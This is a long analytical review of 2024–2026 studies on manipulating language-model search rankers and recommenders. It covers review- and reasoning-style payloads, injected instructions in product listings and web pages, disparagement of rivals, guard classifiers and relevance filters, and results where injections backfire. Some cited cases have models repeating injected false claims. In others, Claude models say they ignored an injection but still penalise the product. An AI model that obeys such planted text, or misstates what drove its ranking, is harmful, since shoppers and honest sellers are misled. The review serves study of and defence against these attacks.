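| Payload | Gemini-2.5 Pro | Claude-4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's method | 31.5 | 33.5 | 30.0 |
| Pfrommer and colleagues' method | 29.5 | 34.5 | 29.5 |
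| StealthRank | 40.0 | 43.5 | 38.5 |
| Rank Anything First | 46.0 | 48.5 | 41.0 |
| Reasoning, revised with GPT-4o | 63.0 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Review, revised with GPT-4o | 68.0 | 67.5 | 58.0 |

When the attacker had no access to the target model, the reasoning and review payloads lost 14 to 24 points but still did better than the older methods. Some of the remaining lead may come from GPT-4o writing better than Llama-3.1-8B. As in the earlier comparisons, the researchers found that their own method worked best. Their lab at the University of Illinois also links to TopCited.AI, a platform based on this research for raising visibility in AI search, so the lab may have an interest in strong results.

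### Fluency and filters

An operator might hope to catch payloads because they read oddly. One automatic measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict a text well. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If every token had a probability of one in 30, the perplexity would be 30. The measure reflects how predictable the wording is, and a false review can be as predictable as an honest one.

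Jin and colleagues calculated perplexity with GPT-2, a 2019 model, and asked 20 people to rate samples for fluency and judge whether each sample had been manipulated.

| Text | Perplexity | Fluency, 1 to 5 | Judged manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30–31 | 4.7 | 12.0% |
| String | 1,488–1,572 | 1.2 | 98.5% |
| Reasoning | 68–75 | 3.7 | 62.1% |
| Review | 31–33 | 4.6 | 18.4% |

The paper says that payloads written as reasoning and as reviews both read naturally, but people flagged most of the reasoning samples. The review samples were much harder to spot. It is also unclear how many judgements the percentages represent. If 20 people each judged five samples of each kind, there would be 100 judgements per kind, which cannot produce a rate of 98.5 or 62.1 per cent.

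They then tried three filters. The next table shows how often the target still came first with GPT-4o in Home & Kitchen.

| Filter | String | Reasoning | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| Perplexity above 50 | 0.0% | 3.5% | 72.5% |
| List of typical reasoning phrases | 33.0% | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| More than 4,000 words | 33.0% | 31.0% | 62.0% |

The perplexity filter removed nearly all the successful reasoning payloads and few of the reviews. Jin and colleagues chose its threshold after seeing the perplexity of the same kinds of text, so it looks more precise than it would be in practice. The phrase list includes everyday words such as "first" and "then", so it would probably also catch many honest listings. Jin and colleagues don't report how many honest listings any of the filters removed.

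The length result is puzzling. The paper reports that a round of work on a reasoning payload with GPT-4o used about 1,300 tokens in total, far fewer than a 4,000-word text would need. The payloads are therefore too short to explain why this limit more than halved the success of reasoning payloads, unless many of the listings were already very long.

### From shopping lists to passages

A shopper who asks for the best air fryer wants a recommendation, and several answers may be reasonable. A question about how long boiled eggs keep has a more definite answer, which a passage either provides or does not, so a payload arguing that a refrigerator listing is the best result has much less to support it. The payload could state a storage time, but the listing would then answer the question and might deserve a higher grade if the answer were correct.

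Most targets in ProductBench were also presumably the kind of product the shopper wanted, since Amazon's search had ranked them tenth. Qian et al. and Yin et al., by contrast, could choose passages that human assessors had graded irrelevant. ProductBench has no such grades, so its promotion rates don't show how much worse the recommendations became.

Length is another difference. The paper's printed reasoning example is about 250 words long. Added to an average MS MARCO passage of 56 words, it would make up more than 80 per cent of the combined text.

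All the main tests are frozen-context tests, so the list of ten products stayed fixed while Jin and colleagues revised the added text. They knew the query and could write comparisons with the other nine products. A website owner usually does not know what a user will ask or which passages will appear alongside the page, and may not be able to query the search system's reranker repeatedly. In the transfer test, Jin and colleagues had no access to the target model but still knew the query and the competing products.

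Jin and colleagues found somewhat lower rates for travel itineraries than for shopping, where payloads written as reasoning or reviews had done better; for itineraries, they put the target first in 68.5 to 76 per cent of trials. In a small test on MS MARCO passages, the rates were close to the shopping results. Both tests kept the fixed list and the repeated access. Search Engine Journal's *How Researchers Reverse-Engineered LLMs For A Ranking Experiment* points out that the researchers queried the models through an API, so the results do not directly measure the companies' consumer search products. Newer models have since replaced all four.

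### Later evidence from web pages

In July 2026, Caville, Kayser and colleagues, in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on real web pages. Their four queries asked for restaurants, wildlife tours, hotels and vegan pizza in named cities. They saved the pages that each model's search tool found, altered a copy of one page, and gave the model the same pages in the same order. The target, a real business, was missing from the original recommendations in seven of the eight combinations of query and model, and came last of three in the eighth.

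As a baseline, Caville and colleagues ran the unaltered pages 160 times, and the target never came first. They then tried 23 kinds of edit, with up to 20 revisions for each. In the four combinations where they tried every kind, the target came first at some point in 43.5 per cent of trials. In the other four, they tested only eight of the more successful kinds, which raised the overall result to 62 of 124 trials, or 50 per cent. Success ranged from 26 to 100 per cent across the eight combinations, which are a small sample for estimating a general rate.

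Only 12 of the 124 trials succeeded on the first attempt. In the full tests with Sonnet 5, none of the 46 trials did, but 12 succeeded within 20 attempts. A seller who could not see the rankings and try again would have had much less success.

A payload can also succeed by luck when trials stop at the first success, so Caville and colleagues ran each of the 62 successful payloads ten more times in fresh sessions. The target came first in 80.5 per cent of these runs (93.6 per cent for Haiku 4.5 and 58.3 per cent for Sonnet 5). These figures exclude trials that never succeeded, and counting those as zero lowers the rates to about 59 per cent for Haiku 4.5 and 22 per cent for Sonnet 5.

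Caville and colleagues also compared claims with commands. The claims presented the target's high ranking as ordinary page content, such as an entry in a list or an answer to a common question. The commands told the model how to rank the businesses. In visible page text, claims put the target first in 10 of 12 trials and commands in 2 of 12. On a scale of places gained, where 0 means no movement and 1 the largest possible gain, claims averaged 0.96 and commands 0.21. In the labels of links and images, claims averaged 0.56 and commands 0.15. Some of Sonnet 5's answers described the commands as embedded instructions and identified the page containing them, but the models did not consistently flag the claims.

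These results support CORE's premise that text can change a ranking by supplying apparent evidence. They do not directly test its payloads, which are written as step-by-step arguments or customer reviews rather than bare claims to be ranked first. They also do not show that the fixed instructions from the passage experiments have stopped working, because the commands were worded differently, the pages were much longer than MS MARCO passages, and the models were newer.

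In one Sonnet 5 example, when the target ranked second, the answer attributed an invented statistic to the business, saying that it "markets itself as" top-rated. When the target ranked first, the answer stated the statistic as fact. Caville and colleagues suggest that recommenders could give less weight to ranking claims that no independent source supports, but they did not test this defence. Like Jin and colleagues, they also did not test whether a live search would still retrieve the altered page.

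## May 2026: whether altered documents survive retrieval and reranking

Jin and colleagues' altered listings always reached the model. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin and colleagues instead put altered product listings back into the search index and tracked them through retrieval, reranking and the final answer. Optimised strings almost never reached the answer and fixed instructions rarely did, but reasoning and review payloads reached it about half the time.

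### Three points where a listing can fail

The shopping pipeline sends ten products to the reranker, five to the generator and three into the answer. The queries and products came from Amazon's ESCI dataset, which includes human grades marking each product as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. Yin and colleagues kept the 1,294 queries with at least 40 graded products and drew 200 for BM25 and 200 for a dense retriever, with 55 queries in both sets. Qwen3-8B was both the listwise reranker and the generator.

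The targets came from a run on clean products. One set contained products that the reranker had ranked tenth, and the other contained products it had ranked sixth, just below the cut-off, so neither could appear in the clean answer. The tenth-place targets were split evenly among the four relevance grades, so a quarter were irrelevant to the query.

Yin and colleagues measured three things:

- Retrieval survival is the share of altered listings that the retriever still returns in its top ten.
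- Reranking exposure is the share that the reranker then places in its top five.
- Generation success is the share whose titles appear among the three recommendations.

A listing has to pass each point to reach the next. In the frozen-context test, every listing survives retrieval by design, so only the end-to-end test can show what retrieval removes.

Yin and colleagues tested seven kinds of payload. One was the instruction from the passage experiments that replaces the ranking criterion, and two were Jin and colleagues' reasoning and review payloads. The other four came from older methods for manipulating product rankings, three of which use a model's weights to optimise a short string. Yin and colleagues optimised those strings on Qwen3-8B itself, which should have favoured the attacker.

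### A hundred altered listings

Suppose 100 altered listings, all originally in tenth place, enter the BM25 pipeline. With the fixed instruction, BM25 returns about 51 of them, the reranker puts 16 in its top five, and the generator recommends 12. With the reasoning payload, the numbers are 91, 63 and 48. BM25 therefore drops about 49 listings with the instruction, but only 9 with the reasoning payload, before the language model processes any of them.

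The table gives results for all seven payloads with tenth-place targets. The three percentages in the end-to-end columns are retrieval survival, reranking exposure and generation success. The last column gives generation success in the frozen-context test, first for BM25 and then for the dense retriever.

| Payload | BM25, end-to-end | Dense, end-to-end | Frozen-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion-replacing instruction | 50.5 / 15.5 / 12.0 | 68.0 / 25.5 / 17.5 | 41.0 / 46.0 |
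| Reasoning | 91.0 / 62.5 / 48.0 | 98.5 / 72.5 / 59.0 | 44.5 / 54.5 |
| Review | 89.5 / 61.0 / 46.5 | 95.0 / 61.5 / 47.0 | 51.5 / 58.5 |
| Pfrommer and colleagues' method | 89.5 / 40.5 / 39.5 | 87.0 / 45.5 / 41.0 | 57.0 / 56.5 |
| StealthRank | 74.0 / 3.0 / 1.0 | 79.5 / 6.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 2.5 |
| Rank Anything First | 78.0 / 4.0 / 2.5 | 75.5 / 4.0 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 2.0 |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's method | 66.5 / 1.0 / 0.5 | 76.0 / 3.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 0.5 |

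The instruction and the reasoning payload differ mainly in how many listings reach the generator. With BM25, the generator recommended 77 per cent of the listings it received containing the instruction, and the same share of those containing the reasoning payload. Choosing three of the final five listings at random would include any given listing 60 per cent of the time.

The optimised strings, by contrast, had already failed in the frozen-context test, where none had a success rate above 2.5 per cent. Yin and colleagues describe them as collapsing in the full pipeline, but hardly any of the listings that retrieval removed, about a quarter of the total, would have succeeded anyway.

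The frozen-context rates for reasoning and review payloads are also well below those of Jin and colleagues, who put the target first in about 80 per cent of trials. In the frozen-context test, 45 to 59 per cent of targets appeared anywhere among three recommendations. Neither test included retrieval, so it can't explain the gap. The tests used different models and products, and the frozen-context payloads were written by Qwen3-8B with at most five rounds of revision.

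### Did frozen-context tests overstate the threat?

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated how effective these attacks are. Their tenth-place results support this. Generation success, averaged over all seven payloads and both retrievers, fell from 30.0 per cent in the frozen-context test to 22.7 per cent end-to-end.

For sixth-place targets, the two averages are almost identical, at 32.9 and 33.1 per cent. The fixed instruction's success rate still fell in the full pipeline, from 48.0 to 28.0 per cent with BM25 and from 42.5 to 30.0 per cent with the dense retriever. But the reasoning payload's success rate rose from 57.0 to 63.5 per cent with BM25 and from 55.0 to 75.5 per cent with the dense retriever. Review payloads also did better in the full pipeline. A frozen-context test can therefore understate or overstate a threat, depending on the payload and the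 starting rank.

The choice of model also limits the conclusion about fixed instructions. In the same team's February study, the criterion-replacing instruction was far more effective in listwise ranking with Qwen3-14B than with Qwen3-8B. A larger reranker might have promoted many more of the listings that survived retrieval, although it could not have recovered the half that BM25 had already dropped.

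### How added text changes retrieval

An instruction that mentions neither the query nor the product makes a listing longer without improving its BM25 match, and can move the listing's vector away from the query's. Yin and colleagues attribute the instruction's losses to this dilution.

The reasoning payloads had the opposite effect because the process that produced them tended to repeat the shopper's query. Both retrievers can score a document higher when it contains the query, much as the rerankers did in Tamber and Lin's study when queries were pasted into passages. The May 2026 study did not test reasoning payloads without the repeated query, so how much of their success came from the argument is unknown.

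Starting position also affected whether altered listings survived retrieval. On average, 79.9 per cent of those the reranker had put tenth survived, compared with 88.5 per cent of those it had put sixth. Tenth-place products were probably often near the retriever's own cut-off, where a small loss of score would remove them. A first stage that returned 100 candidates, as in many passage-ranking tests, would presumably drop fewer altered listings.

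The two retriever columns in the table can't be compared directly because most of their queries differ. On the 55 shared queries, only the reasoning payload's results differed consistently between the retrievers. The dense retriever's pipeline ranked it about 2.2 places higher and increased its reranking exposure by about 20 percentage points. This difference is tentative because Yin and colleagues compared 14 combinations of payload and starting rank without correcting for the number of tests.

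### The reranker can promote a listing or cut it off

Retrieval losses explain only part of the instruction's poor result. In the frozen-context test with BM25, the reranker ranked 65 per cent of the listings with the instruction in its top five. If retrieval had been the only new obstacle, about 33 per cent should have reached the top five end-to-end, but only 15.5 per cent did.

Input order may account for much of the rest. Yin and colleagues gave the same ten products separately to the reranker and directly to the generator, then moved the altered listing between the sixth and tenth slots. The table shows how often the tenth-place targets reached the reranker's top three or the generator's three recommendations.

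| Payload | Reranker, sixth slot | Reranker, tenth slot | Generator, sixth slot | Generator, tenth slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion-replacing instruction | 31.2 | 66.2 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| Reasoning | 42.8 | 58.8 | 39.2 | 30.5 |
| Review | 43.5 | 61.5 | 40.2 | 30.2 |
| Pfrommer and colleagues' method | 40.0 | 57.8 | 86.5 | 77.5 |

The reranker favoured the last slot, while the generator favoured the earlier one. The experiment compared only these two slots, so it does not show that either preference holds across the whole list. The frozen-context test kept these targets in the last slot, which the reranker favoured. In the end-to-end test, a surviving listing could occupy any of the ten slots.

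These opposite preferences can work together, because a listing that the reranker moves from the bottom to the top reaches the generator in a more favourable place. In another frozen-context test, adding the reranker raised generation success by an average of 16.5 points. The gain was 25.5 points for the four payloads in the table above and 4.5 points for the optimised strings.

Passing only the top five products to the generator then reduced success by an average of 4.6 points. The cut-off barely affected the fixed instruction, which usually either reached the top five or would have failed anyway. It reduced the success of Pfrommer and colleagues' method by 17 points, because the reranker often ranked those listings sixth to tenth. Their payloads had a strong effect on the generator but a weaker one on the reranker, even though both were the same model with different prompts.

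Unlike ProductBench, ESCI includes relevance grades, so the attacks' effects can be compared between good and poor matches. Yin and colleagues report that reasoning and review payloads had large effects on nDCG@5 for targets of every grade, including irrelevant ones. Pfrommer and colleagues' method was noticeably weaker with irrelevant products.

These results all come from one model and one kind of search. The pipeline also used only product titles and bullet points, whereas a real shop can also use ratings and sales history, which are harder for a seller to fake. Yin and colleagues note that such signals could make the attacks less effective than in their tests.

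### Guards and the problem of rare attacks

An operator can also put a guard, a classifier that flags suspicious text, in front of the language model. Yin and colleagues tested three existing guards and then trained their own version of the smallest, Prompt Guard 2, on altered and clean listings from 104 queries.

They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of attacks that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The table gives F1 in per cent. The balanced test had equal numbers of altered and clean listings, and the pipeline test had about one altered listing for every nine clean ones.

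| Payload | Llama Guard 4, balanced | Qwen3Guard, balanced | Prompt Guard 2, balanced | Trained guard, balanced | Trained guard, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion-replacing instruction | 21.0 | 1.5 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 79.2 |
| Reasoning | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 85.2 |
| Review | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 98.1 | 84.4 |
| Pfrommer and colleagues' method | 19.7 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 95.4 | 78.9 |
| StealthRank | 25.7 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 98.4 | 82.6 |
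| Rank Anything First | 21.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90.4 | 76.2 |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's method | 73.8 | 1.5 | 80.6 | 98.6 | 82.1 |

The existing guards missed nearly all the reasoning and review payloads, the two kinds that worked best in the full pipeline. Prompt Guard 2 caught most of the fixed instructions, which contain obvious signs of an injection, and raised no false alarms. The trained guard did well on every payload in the balanced test, with an average F1 of 96.9 per cent, but its average fell to 81.2 per cent in the pipeline test.

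Most of this fall comes from the higher proportion of clean listings in the pipeline test. If a guard catches every altered listing and wrongly flags 3 per cent of clean ones, it raises 103 alarms on 100 altered and 100 clean listings, 3 of them false. With 900 clean listings instead of 100, the same guard raises 127 alarms, 27 of them false, and its F1 drops from 98.5 to 88.1 per cent. About 29 per cent of alarms in the study's pipeline test were false, compared with 21 per cent in this example, so the guard may also have flagged a slightly larger share of clean listings in that test.

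Even the pipeline test assumes that someone has altered one of the ten products behind nearly every query. If only one listing in a thousand were altered, the guard in the example would raise about 30 false alarms for each real attack, so an operator who removed every flagged listing would mostly remove honest sellers' listings.

### Payloads the guard has not seen

Yin and colleagues trained and tested their guard on different queries but the same seven kinds of payload. They conclude that the attacks follow a simple, consistent pattern. Their results are good evidence that a guard can learn these payloads, but much weaker evidence about payloads written by another model or laid out differently.

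Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this problem for attack detectors that read a language model's internal state, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. A detector for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the training and test examples came from the same datasets. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it. Across four models, the gap was 8.0 to 16.5 points, partly because the detectors had learned to recognise the datasets.

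False alarms can also increase on unfamiliar text. Shire and Kim (2026) report in *PIDS-Bench* that a detector with an F1 above 98 per cent on familiar data wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless security-related prompts. They chose these prompts as a stress test, so an ordinary shop should see a lower rate. Training on difficult harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on similar ones, but not on prompts from outside sources.

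Yin and colleagues did not include the harder test of an adaptive attacker, who adjusts the text to get past a known defence. Fomin cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which such attacks bypassed twelve recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks.

### MINE: filtering by relevance

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, a paper from November, tried to avoid the need to recognise attacks at all. Their filter keeps the parts of the retrieved text that best match the user's question and discards the rest. It splits the text into short spans, converts each into a vector, and looks for the set of spans *S* with the highest value of

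$$-\frac{1}{2}\log\left(1-\cos(q,c_S)^2\right)-0.4\,V(S)$$

where *q* is the question's vector, $c_S$ is the average direction of the chosen spans, and *V(S)* measures how far those spans are from that average. The first term rewards relevance. It is 0.22 when the cosine similarity is 0.6 and 0.51 when it is 0.8. The second term penalises a span that is unlike the others, such as an advertisement in an article about architecture.

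Checking every possible set of spans would take too long, so the software gives each span a weight and adjusts all the weights together over 20 steps. It keeps the five highest-weighted spans from a short text or 40 from a long one. The method needs no examples of attacks.

Phan and colleagues tested it on 694 questions, each with a short text and an expanded version of about 4,000 words. For Llama-3.1-70B, the table gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the percentage of cases in which the model carried out the injected task. INDIRECT-PIA is a detector trained on labelled attacks.

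| Test | No defence | INDIRECT-PIA | MINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five fixed attack styles, short text | 39.4 / 70.5 | 69.0 / 0.0 | 91.9 / 0.6 |
| Conversational style only, short text | 0.4 / 97.8 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 92.2 / 0.1 |
| Adaptive attack, short text | 13.7 / 90.2 | 6.2 / 0.0 | 85.5 / 4.8 |
| Adaptive attack, long text | 2.9 / 98.9 | 23.2 / 0.0 | 65.1 / 23.2 |

The trained detector blocked every attack, but with one conversational style the model could then answer only 4 per cent of the questions, evidently because the detector had removed the useful text too. Measuring only the attack success rate would have missed this loss.

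MINE kept nearly all the useful text against fixed attacks. It was much weaker on long texts when the attacker knew its algorithm and settings and matched the injected text to the topic, and 23.2 per cent of those attacks succeeded.

Phan and colleagues assume that injected text usually pursues an unrelated goal. Reasoning and review payloads do not fit this assumption because they discuss the kind of product the shopper asked for. A relevance filter could keep them or even move them to the top. Phan and colleagues did not test such payloads, and they measured whether a model performed an injected task, not whether a ranking changed.

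### Rerankers as filters for poisoned passages

Related studies examine poisoning, in which an attacker adds whole documents to a collection to make the generator give a false answer of the attacker's choosing. Several found that a reranker blocks many such documents. The rerankers in the three studies below are smaller models trained to score relevance, not general language models prompted to rank passages.

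In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026), who was not part of the team behind *The Ranking Blind Spot*, found that reranking had a modest effect. On Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, a reranker with 22 million parameters reduced the share of poisoned documents in the top ten from 84.6 to 73.2 per cent. The share of answers that endorsed the false claim fell from 57.5 to 46.8 per cent, but rose to 51.2 per cent when the attacker took the reranker into account.

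*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger fall in attack success on MS MARCO. Three earlier attacks succeeded in 84 to 93 per cent of cases when the pipeline had only a retriever and a generator, but in 15 to 36 per cent when it also had a reranker and split documents into chunks. The researchers made both changes together, so the results do not show how much the reranker contributed. An attack designed for the longer pipeline still succeeded about 90 per cent of the time.

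*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a November study by Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), examines the reranker's effect more closely. For each of 500 MS MARCO questions, Yang and colleagues added five poisoned documents to the collection. In one pipeline, the retriever's top five passages went straight to Llama3-8B. In the other, a small reranker first chose five from the retriever's top 100. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer and, in brackets, the share of the five passages that was poisoned.

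| Kind of poisoned document | No reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 74.6% (71%) | 4.8% (0%) |
| False answer presented as an update (CorruptRAG-AK) | 88.4% (93%) | 5.6% (1%) |
| Plausible false passage | 13.8% (13%) | 25.2% (22%) |
| Passage designed to pass the reranker | 74.6% (83%) | 53.0% (56%) |

The reranker kept every document with injected instructions from reaching the generator, so the remaining 4.8 per cent must be cases where the generator gave the attacker's answer for some other reason. Plausible false passages succeeded more often with the reranker, probably because it moved them up from lower in the retriever's list. The reranker was trained to judge relevance, so it can rank a passage highly even if the passage is false.

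The reranker may not account for all of the large falls. Many of the older attacks put the question into the poisoned document to help retrieval. Yang and colleagues removed this advantage by appending the question to every candidate before reranking. With only one poisoned document per question, the attack designed for rerankers succeeded in 31.6 per cent of cases.

Other defences compare the candidates with one another. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes GRADA, which builds a graph of similarities between retrieved documents to suppress poisoned ones. Phan and colleagues tested RAGDefender, which groups passages by similarity. With Llama-3.1-70B, it reduced the success rate of fixed injections from 70.5 to 52.3 per cent on short texts, but on long texts the rate rose from 75.5 to 81.0 per cent.

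Yin and colleagues' reranker did almost the opposite, promoting many of the injected instructions it received. One likely reason is that Qwen3-8B can follow an instruction inside a listing, while a small relevance model mostly treats it as text that does not answer the query. But the two studies also differ in payloads, collections and candidate lists, and neither ran both kinds of reranker on the same altered documents.

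## June 2026: an injected instruction can lower the document that carries it

Most injection tests measure how far a payload raises the candidate that contains it. Injected text can also lower a candidate in three ways. In displacement, a candidate drops because another moves above it. In the February study, for example, irrelevant passages pushed relevant ones down and lowered nDCG. In disparagement, the injected text attacks a rival candidate, as if the refrigerator listing called the page about boiled eggs a hoax. In backfire, the model ranks the candidate containing the injection lower than it would have without the injection.

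### Text that attacks a rival

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, studied displacement and disparagement on commercial systems. They built web pages for invented cameras, books and news outlets, then asked two search engines that use language models to write answers, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, to choose among them. When two cameras were comparable and neither page carried an injection, Bing always recommended both. When one page carried an injection promoting its own camera, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other, whose page had not changed.

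Other injections targeted rivals directly. One page contained an instruction for Bing to trust a single news provider, hosted elsewhere, and ignore the rest. This worked in at most 25 per cent of trials, compared with 95 to 100 per cent when a product's own page carried the injection. Calling one news story a hoax worked much better, but Bing's answers then tended to cite the page containing the accusation.

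Nestaas and colleagues also added a footnote to their lab's GitHub page, calling the page the only reliable source about the lab and telling models to leave out the lab's official website. GPT-4o repeated the claim in all eight runs in which it read the page, and never cited the official site. Claude 3 Opus repeated the claim in all seven of its runs. It cited the official site in five of those runs, and in four of the five it did so to warn readers against the site.

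When several competing pages carried injections, Claude 3 Opus often declined to recommend anything. Nestaas and colleagues call the competition a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller gains by adding an injection whatever the others do, but all lose recommendations if everyone does. These results date from early 2024, and Microsoft said at the time that it was building further protections.

Later tests mostly measure the attacker's gain, not the rival's loss. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, tried two attacks modelled on the 2024 work, giving a Gemini model five documents per query. The altered document's visibility score, which reflects how much of the answer cites it and how early, rose from 20 to about 31 per cent. If the five scores add up to 100, as the starting value suggests, the other four documents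 lost about 11 points between them. Wu and colleagues don't report that loss separately, so we can't tell whether the other documents lost visibility because the attack disparaged them or only because the altered document took up more of the answer. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, compared 15 ways of editing a product description on four language models, but counted only upward movement as success and did not test attacks on a named rival.

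Disparagement cannot work in pointwise ranking, where a payload affects only its own passage's score.

### Forty documents about earbuds

The main evidence that injection can backfire comes from *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026). Each model received 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds and a request to recommend two products in order. Four documents covered the target, the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3. The product is not well known, and without the documents, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 never recommended it in 100 trials each.

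Paeng altered one of the four documents, a blog review, and measured the percentage of trials in which the target appeared in the top two. One version added a command to recommend the product, repeated in three places, which made the review about 10 per cent longer. A persuasive version without the command told an emotional story about the product, stressed that it was new and claimed without support that it was number one. A combined version contained the command, the persuasion and a sensational opening, and was about three times as long as the original. The table shows the results.

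| Model | Trials per version | Unaltered | Persuasion | Instruction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 17 | 24 | 40 | 67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 14 | 37 | 12 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 26 | 70 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 54 | 66 | 8 | 0 |

The instruction more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's rate but cut Opus's from 27 trials in 50 to 4. Sonnet's rate also fell, while Haiku's barely changed. Persuasion without an instruction raised all four rates, although Opus's rise from 27 trials to 33 is small enough that it could be chance.

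Paeng tested the instruction alone on only these four of the study's seven models. The other three, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, received the instruction in a lengthened review, and their rates rose from 24–44 per cent to 82–100 per cent. With the same lengthened review, Sonnet's rate was 4 per cent and Opus's was 14 per cent.

Length does not explain the drop. When Paeng replaced the review with genuine Edifier reviews about three times as long, the rates were 66 per cent for Opus and 40 per cent for Sonnet, both above the unaltered level. Neither model refused to answer or returned unreadable output, so a shopper would have seen an ordinary recommendation. Better-known products took the target's place, with Apple's AirPods Pro 3 in the top two in 43 of Opus's 50 combined trials.

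### Worse than removing the document

To measure what rate the other three Edifier documents would produce alone, Paeng replaced the review with one about a Sennheiser product, which neither Opus nor Sonnet ever put in the top two. Opus's rate fell from 54 to 28 per cent. With the combined version of the review in place, the rate was zero, even though the same three unaltered documents were still in the prompt. If Opus had merely ignored the altered review, the rate should have been about 28 per cent. The lower rate suggests that the favourable material in the other three documents also lost influence.

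The combined version makes several changes at once, so the instruction-only result is a useful check. Opus's rate there was 8 per cent, also below 28 per cent. If the two true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur in only about 2 per cent of such experiments. Sonnet's results give much weaker support. Its rate was 8 per cent both with the review removed and with the instruction added, as would be expected if it ignored the altered review.

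Paeng proposes that the model lowers its trust in the whole brand. But the test recorded which products the model chose, not how it treated each document, so Opus may have counted the manipulation against the product while still relying on the other reviews. Paeng also acknowledges that a reaction to surface keywords would produce the same results. A general loss of trust in the documents is less likely, because an injection in an Apple document did not significantly change how often any of the three Claude models chose Edifier.

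Paeng repeated the combined version with Apple and Samsung earbuds. Opus's recommendation rate fell from 76 to 42 per cent for Apple and from 34 to 20 per cent for Samsung, but the Samsung drop could be chance. Sonnet's rate rose for one brand and fell for the other, and both changes could also be chance. Haiku recommended both products more often. Paeng did not test the instruction alone on either brand.

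Backfire could give an attacker a new way to harm a competitor, by publishing a review that appears to promote the competitor's product and contains an obvious injection. The comparison between 28 and 0 per cent comes close to testing this, since it amounts to adding one manipulated review to three honest ones. The attacker would still need to get that review into the search results, which the experiment did not test.

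### Warnings, criteria and reasoning

Paeng then changed the operator's prompt while keeping the instruction-only review. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the target ranked in the top two, with 50 trials per cell.

| Change to the prompt | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| General warning about advertising and manipulation | 12 | 2 |
| Specific warning to ignore injected instructions | 20 | 6 |
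| Specific warning plus objective product criteria | 34 | 6 |
| Objective product criteria only | 36 | 22 |
| Example of ignoring one document but not the brand | 0 | 2 |
| Free reasoning before the ranking | 6 | 0 |
| Reasoning that starts with a check for injections | 4 | 0 |
| Unaltered documents, original prompt | 54 | 26 |

Telling the model to judge battery life, noise cancelling, price and similar features helped more than any warning. With these criteria alone, Sonnet's rate was 22 per cent, two trials short of the original 26 per cent, so Paeng's conclusion that no change restored the original rate is too strong for Sonnet. Paeng did not run the criteria prompt on the unaltered documents, so it is also unclear how the criteria would have affected the target without an injection.

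When the prompt required the models to reason first and check for injections, both identified the injection in every trial. In 96 per cent of trials, they also wrote that they would ignore it and neither favour nor penalise the product. Opus still included the target in its top two in only 2 of 50 trials, compared with 36 of 50 with unaltered documents and a different reasoning prompt. An operator reading the explanation would have had no reason to suspect a penalty. In the earlier tool-use study, Qwen3-8B noted injections but took no defensive action, so a model's statement that it has recognised an injection seems to be a poor guide to the injection's effect in either direction.

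### Is safety training the cause?

Paeng attributes the drop to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models to follow a set of written principles. On this account, a model treats the injection as a safety violation and then avoids the product associated with it. The GPT models, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, follow the instruction instead.

The experiment does not isolate this cause. Paeng counts OpenAI's method as safety training too, so safety training in general cannot explain the difference between the two families, which also differ in training data and size, among other things. Haiku had the same broad kind of safety training as Opus and Sonnet but showed no significant drop, and the combined version raised its rate from 14 to 48 per cent. Paeng acknowledges that size might explain the difference within the Claude family. A stronger test would compare versions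 of one model with and without the relevant training.

Other studies confirm that models react differently to instructions, but they don't establish why. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested sellers' pages that addressed the AI directly and made a flawed product more prominent. Compared with truthful pages in the same format, these pages increased how often the product reached the top three by 73 percentage points with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, and by 83 points with Devstral Small 2. Promotion therefore also occurs with models from developers other than OpenAI.

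Caville and colleagues found a large difference between two Claude models. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible gain in rank, commands in visible page text averaged 0.38 with Haiku 4.5 and 0.04 with Sonnet 5. Claims worked well on both, at 1.00 and 0.92. For one query, they gave both models the same altered pages. Payloads developed on Haiku put the target first in every Haiku run but in only 17.5 per cent of Sonnet runs, while payloads developed on Sonnet succeeded in every Haiku run. These results show that Sonnet 5 resists commands, but not whether commands backfire on it, because the target started outside the recommended list in every Sonnet context and could not fall any further.

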